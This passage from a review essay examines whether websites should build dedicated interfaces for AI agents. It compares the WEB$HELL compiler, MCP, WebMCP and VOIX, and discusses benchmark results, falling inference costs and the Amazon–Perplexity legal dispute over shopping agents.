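*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to provide the benefits of a uniform interface without requiring anything from websites. The software, from Yonsei University, sits between the agent and the browser. It converts each live page into a standard set of records and stores them, so the agent can search a page or reread part of it without rereading the whole page. The conversion follows fixed rules based on the page's HTML and uses no language model.

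For example, the code for a drop-down menu of clothing sizes marks it as a menu and lists the sizes inside it, but the label "clothing size" may be in a separate element. The compiler combines these into one record of what the agent can do (select an option), what the options are and what they mean. The record also has a short address. To choose medium, the agent sends that address with the value for medium. The software then operates the real menu, converts the updated page and reports what changed. The agent no longer has to open the menu to learn which sizes exist, as it did with screenshots.

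Kim and colleagues tested the system on six benchmarks against three other ways of giving an agent access to the web, all with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The last benchmark is scored out of 100 and the others out of 1.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | WEB$HELL | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | Fills in tables from many websites | 0.782 | 0.745 |
| SealQA | Answers questions on which search results conflict | 0.720 | 0.665 |
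| WebArena-Verified | Completes tasks on copies of typical websites | 0.679 | 0.578 |
| WebWalkerQA | Finds answers by browsing within one site | 0.671 | 0.636 |
| DeepResearchBench | Writes research reports | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepWeb-Bench | Works out figures from many sources | 31.11 | 28.37 |

The largest accuracy gain came on WebArena-Verified, where agents have to operate websites as well as read them. Costs hardly changed, with a navigation task costing $0.022, compared with $0.024 for the cheapest alternative. The differences on search and research tasks were even smaller.

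Kim and colleagues also tested one part of the design separately. In their system, each piece of information normally carries references to related actions, so an agent that finds an item's status also finds the control that changes it. When they removed these references and made the agent look up the controls in a separate list, success fell and costs rose on both navigation benchmarks. This supports Lù and colleagues' view that agents need a representation made for them, but here the representation came from the agent's side rather than the website's.

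Agent-side methods can also save tokens but reduce accuracy. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) describes OdoBot, an agent that works from a model of how a web application behaves. OdoBot used about 20,000 tokens per task and completed 76.4% of the tasks, while Agent-E, an established agent, used 35,200 tokens per task and completed 85.3%.

Kim and colleagues did not compare their system with an interface built by a website, so their results don't show how much a site's cooperation would add. Their compiler also depends on decent HTML, so it has little information to use when a generic element only looks like a button.

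The website gains nothing from this arrangement and may be worse off. After each search, the software fetches several of the top results in case the agent needs them. In the test that fetched ten at a time, the agent looked at about one in ten of the stored pages. This approach makes websites serve pages that the agent never reads, although an AWI is supposed to reduce the load on them.

### Cost as models get cheaper

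In all three studies, agents do better when they get a clear description of the site and actions that suit the task, but the studies don't show that the website has to provide these. Agents given a tidier view of the page were about as accurate as agents given hundreds of APIs, and on vague requests, agents using ordinary pages did about as well as those using MCP. The case for site-built interfaces is stronger on cost and time. In the Mannheim shops, they cut cost by half to four-fifths and time by about four-fifths.

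The cost advantage may matter less as models get cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The price falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches the score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If web tasks followed the average, the task that cost $0.52 on ordinary pages would cost $0.04 after a year, less than it cost through NLWeb in the study.

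But the NLWeb task would also get cheaper, falling to under one cent, so it would still cost a fifth as much. The saving per task would shrink from 42 cents to about 3. Someone who sends an agent on a few errands a week wouldn't notice 3 cents, but a company running a million tasks a day would save about $32,000 daily.

Web tasks may not follow the average, since Epoch AI's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games. The rate varies even within mathematics: *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Newer models can also use more tokens. Toby Ord argues that recent training methods improve models mainly by having them write longer outputs, which makes each task more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the cost of any given level of ability still falls fast.

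The Mannheim results show both effects. GPT-5 was cheaper than GPT-4.1 per input token but cost more per task on ordinary pages, at $0.50 compared with $0.32. GPT-5 mini cost $0.08 per task on those pages, but it was less accurate than GPT-5 on every type of task.

A better interface can make up for much of that lost accuracy. GPT-5 mini using NLWeb cost $0.03 per task, about a seventeenth of what GPT-5 cost on ordinary pages. It scored higher on clearly specified products (0.93 against 0.83) and on cart and checkout tasks (0.74 against 0.64), about the same on vague requests, and lower on finding the cheapest product (0.59 against 0.75). Lou and colleagues likewise found that GPT-5 nano gained the most from tools written by a stronger model. So a better interface could help users of cheap models more than users of the best one.

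Cheaper tokens also don't make browsing faster or reduce what the website pays to serve each page an agent loads. The page agent in the Mannheim shops took 23 steps per task on average, so the user waited nearly five minutes for something that took about one minute through the other routes.

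## Whether websites will build such interfaces, or agents will manage without them

Websites can already offer tools to agents through MCP, as the simulated shops in the Mannheim study did, so an AWI is worth designing only if it offers something more. Lù and colleagues argue that it would, by tracking the site's state and providing uniform actions.

### How an AWI would differ from MCP

An assistant that uses MCP gets access to an outside service through a program called a server. The assistant and server exchange messages in a format called JSON-RPC 2.0, which is stateless, meaning that nothing in it links a request to the previous one.

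Lù and colleagues illustrate why this matters with the example of an agent buying white shoes. The agent requests every pair in a certain size from a shop and receives a list. With an AWI, it could then have the shop sort that list by price. With MCP, they argue, it would have to repeat the whole request with a sort order added, and the shop would have to resend the whole list, which uses bandwidth and time.

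The example isn't very convincing, because a server can store information between requests even if the message format doesn't provide for it. The shop's search tool could return an ID for the list, and its sorting tool could accept that ID. The Mannheim shops must have done something similar, since agents filled a cart and checked out through separate MCP tools, though MCP doesn't require every server to work this way. The search tool could also accept a sort order and return only the ten cheapest pairs, and an agent that already has the full list with prices can sort it itself.

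The argument about uniform actions is stronger. GitHub and GitLab both host code, but a tool for reading a file may require the owner and repository name on GitHub and a project ID on GitLab. Lù and colleagues want an AWI to behave more like FileReader, a JavaScript component that works the same way in every browser. But only a few browser makers had to implement FileReader, whereas the developers of every participating website would have to implement an AWI.

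Uniform actions don't strictly require a new interface either. A working group could agree on a standard set of MCP tools for shops and another for code-hosting sites. The benefit may also be mostly lower cost, as it was in the Mannheim study. Lù and colleagues see MCP as compatible with an AWI, which they suggest could use it to communicate with a web service.

### Tools inside the page

WebMCP, the draft browser feature, is the closest thing to an AWI that browser makers have begun to support. It describes tools in the same way as MCP but puts them in the web page. *WebMCP* (2026), an unofficial community guide, sets out how it works in five steps. In the shoe shop, they might look like this:

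1. The page registers a tool with the browser. It supplies a name ("filter-products"), a description in ordinary language, a schema that lists the inputs (size and colour) and a function to run.
2. The agent asks the browser which tools the page offers.
3. The agent requests a call with inputs that match the schema, here size 10 and white.
4. The browser passes the call to the page, which runs the function within the user's logged-in session.
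5. The function returns a result, such as the matching products, and the agent carries on.

The filter also appears on the page the user sees. If the agent then calls a sorting tool, the page can sort the products already shown there, which is what Lù and colleagues wanted from shared state. WebMCP uses the login and state the page already has, which a developer would have to recreate in a separate MCP server.

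However, each site still defines its own tools. One shop could call a tool "filter-products" while another calls its version "search" and takes different inputs, and a site's description of a tool can be misleading. WebMCP also does little for the paper's principle on hosting. The page has to load before it can register any tools, so the shop still serves the page, and the agent's visit isn't queued.

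WebMCP is a draft by a W3C community group, not a W3C standard. Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* page, last updated in August 2026, lists it as an origin trial, in which websites can sign up to try an experimental feature with their ordinary visitors. According to the community guide, by 5 November Microsoft's Edge was also running a trial, the Brave browser had an experimental version in its assistant, and OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app supported WebMCP. The makers of Firefox and Safari were still discussing their positions. Browsers and agents have started to support WebMCP fairly quickly, but that is little evidence of how many websites will write tools.

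VOIX, a research system from the Technical University of Darmstadt, gives some evidence on how hard that is. Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2025) present it in *Building the Web for Agents* and derive its design principles partly from the paper by Lù and colleagues. VOIX adds two tags to HTML, the language of web pages. The *tool* tag declares an action and its inputs. The *context* tag gives, in plain text, the information the agent needs about the page at that moment, such as the tasks on a to-do list. A browser extension collects the tags and passes them, and nothing else from the site, to a language model that the user has chosen. The website has no access to the user's conversation with the model.

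Schultze and colleagues gave VOIX to 16 people for a three-day hackathon. The participants' web development experience ranged from none to advanced, and all six teams built working applications, including a fitness planner and a flashcard maker. In a graphics editor, a user could click on a shape and say "rotate this by 45 degrees". Participants gave VOIX an average usability score of 72 out of 100, slightly above the industry average of 68.

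The applications were also fast. Rotating a triangle took 1.1 seconds with VOIX. The assistant in Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, had to work out how to use the page and took 89 seconds. The comparison favours VOIX because the teams had built their applications around its tools, but the gap is so large that VOIX would still be faster in a fairer test.

Everyone at the hackathon was building something new, though, and most websites are old. Schultze and colleagues warn that the tools in a large existing site could stop matching the page whenever developers change one and forget to update the other. Developers also have to decide how much each tool should do. Lou and colleagues favoured small tools over ones that do a whole job, but Schultze and colleagues point out that a tool that copies a single click saves the agent little. The teams found it easy to write the tags but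 harder to decide which tools were worth having.

### The restaurant menu and the school district

Many websites have no developer to make these decisions. In *Computer-use models will agentify the long tail of the web*, a talk at a conference for AI engineers, Batra (2026) argues that agents will have to use such sites the way people do. Batra's team makes Navigator, a model that operates websites from screenshots, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

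Batra agrees that agents should use an API where one exists. Flight aggregators already accept a structured request and return structured results, so having an agent click through a flight-search page would be pointless. He expects the most popular websites to offer something similar, but not the rest of the roughly 200 million active sites.

One of his examples is a diner who wants to know whether a restaurant has gluten-free dishes. The easiest of his three restaurant sites has its menu as text, in German. Another has a button that opens the menu as a PDF. The hardest is a Spanish site full of photographs, where the visitor has to recognize "Nuestra carta" as the link to the menu, which is a gallery of blurry images. An interface that filters dishes by ingredient would need data that this restaurant has never put into a structured form.

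Another example is a supplier who wants to know which of the 15,000 to 20,000 school districts in the United States are currently buying laptops. One district has a portal. Another posts scanned PDFs under Finance, then Purchasing, then Current Solicitations. A third releases the information only after a freedom-of-information request, and its staff upload the documents to Google Drive with a scan of the request email.

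Batra doesn't think coding agents would remove this obstacle. He accepts that an agent may eventually be able to write the interface, but says the institution would still have to give the agent access to its systems and change its own way of working, and that institutions change slowly.

He also argues that an agent can't rely on a page's code alone. On one product page, a menu shows three sizes in grey and one in black, and a person can tell that the grey ones have sold out. The menu's HTML doesn't contain the words "sold out". A script checks the quantity in stock and greys out any option at zero, so the sizes turn grey only when the browser draws the page. Batra concludes that agents need to see the page, although they needn't act on it as a person would. A later version of Navigator can write a short program that fills in several fields of a form at once, then check the result in a screenshot.

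If such agents become cheap enough, Batra expects companies to sell them as a service. A customer would submit a task and receive structured data, as they would from an API. Browsers in a data centre would get the data by clicking through the sites, so the websites would not have to build an API themselves.

Batra is probably right about the restaurants and school districts, but nearly all his examples involve finding information. They are weaker evidence about tasks in which an agent changes something, such as an order or an account, where the safety case for an AWI is strongest. Reading screenshots doesn't help with the freedom-of-information request either, because the answer isn't on the website. Small sites also don't always need their own developers to add tools for agents. Many run on shared software for shops or bookings, and the company that makes it could add tools for all its customers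 at once, though this would help a small shop much more than a restaurant with a photographed menu.

### How well agents manage on human pages

Batra reports that Navigator n1.5 succeeded on about 97% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites. Human reviewers judged eight of its 300 attempts wrong. Batra considers this version of the benchmark now too easy to be useful.

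Agents do less well on WebArena-Pro, the benchmark that Lù helped to lead. In the version of *WebArena-Pro* that Mila dates to May 2026, the best agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro and completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps. In the November version, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) report 62.3% for the two best agents. The table shows a selection of their results.

| Agent software | Model | Text and image tasks | Audio and video tasks | All tasks |
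|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT 6.1 Sol | 64.3% | 57.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.3% | 57.0% | 62.3% |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 63.3% | 53.2% | 60.7% |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.5% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| GenericAgent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 41.8% | 30.3% |

The 97% and 62.3% scores come from benchmarks that differ in several ways, so the gap between them doesn't show that Navigator is the better agent. WebArena-Pro copies the kinds of software people log in to, such as email, accounting and customer support, and about a third of its tasks involve more than one application. It is deliberately hard, because it leaves out candidate tasks that an agent solved at the first attempt. Marking is also strict. In one task, the agent has to read a chat about a project and create a file, with a given name, saying that the client meeting has moved to next Thursday. The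 agent fails even if only the file name is wrong.

Audio and video explain little of the gap, since the best agents also failed more than a third of the tasks that used only text and images. Tasks that involved several sites were harder, and Codex completed 52.1% of them, compared with 67.2% of those on a single site.

Better models account for only part of the improvement since May. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 26.2% of the text and image tasks when run in GenericAgent, a simple research framework, and 47.5% in OpenCode, a coding agent. OpenCode and two other coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, operated the applications' ordinary pages through MCP tools for controlling a browser. Much of the improvement therefore came from software on the agent's side and required no changes to websites.

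This progress weakens but doesn't refute the claim that pages designed for humans hold agents back. Nobody has run WebArena-Pro with an AWI for each application, so we don't know how many of the remaining failures they would prevent. AWIs probably wouldn't prevent all of them, because an agent that copies the wrong fact from one application to another would make the same mistake through any interface.

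Cost is no longer much of an obstacle for tasks that matter to the user. The full run with Codex cost $166, or about 55 cents per task including retries. Batra reports that Navigator costs about 80 cents per task on other benchmarks, compared with $2.30 for a larger model.

As a middle course, website owners could make the pages they build for people easier for agents to read. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) does this with a set of page components called Affora. Affora helped agents on pages with a fault that it fixed, and made little difference elsewhere.

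### What website owners would gain

Website owners need a reason to build an AWI, even if building one is easy, and Lù and colleagues expect lower server load to provide it. They argue that agents will visit sites anyway, and that an interface with small images and a queue would spare owners the work of coping with the traffic. They also suggest that sites could offer a sandbox, a separate copy where agents can try several routes to a goal without slowing the site for people.

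This reasoning applies to sites that earn the same amount whether a person or an agent uses them. A small shop earns the same from selling a pair of shoes either way, and a hotel that pays commission to booking sites might welcome direct bookings from agents. But a news site that relies on advertising earns money when people look at its pages. An AWI would make an agent's visit cheaper to serve, but the visit would still bring in no advertising income, so the owner may prefer to block the agent.

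The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon from the user's account. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to click. Amazon objected, and in March 2026 it obtained a preliminary injunction that barred the assistant from its customers' accounts.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the injunction on 4 August. The US law against computer hacking applies to whoever accesses a computer without permission (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court held that the assistant is a tool and that the user accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law failed for the same reason. The court sent the case back to the lower court, and Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service. Amazon asked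 the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

Amazon then changed its approach with two moves that rely on contract law instead of hacking law, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. On the evening of 20 September, it began to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day, it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

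Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and collects data from their accounts. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages, and it wants other companies' agents to respect a site's decision not to take part. Constantin doesn't list server load among the objections to Muse.

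An AWI could settle some of Amazon's complaints. Agents would identify themselves, access controls would keep login details away from them, and Amazon would choose which actions to allow. The complaint about personalization is harder to resolve, because Lù and colleagues want an AWI to leave out whatever the agent doesn't need for its task. Someone who sends an agent to buy batteries doesn't need to see recommendations based on past purchases, but Amazon wants them shown. A shop with the same interest might build an AWI that returns promoted products first, which would give the user's agent a reason to go back to the page built for people.

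Google's case to website owners relies less on server load. On Chrome for Developers, Google tells them that WebMCP tools run visibly on the page and so preserve the site's brand and design. That may reassure a shop whose customers watch the agent work, but it offers less if they use the agent to avoid looking at the page.

The appeals court's ruling could make website owners more willing to build an interface. If they can't use hacking law to keep out an agent that runs on a customer's computer, refusing to build an AWI may just leave agents on the human pages, where owners have less control over what they do. But owners can still block agents by technical means or sue over their terms of service, and the ruling may not protect services like the one Batra describes, which run the browsers in a company's data centre. If Amazon wins its terms-of-service claim, large sites will have much less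 reason to offer agents an interface.
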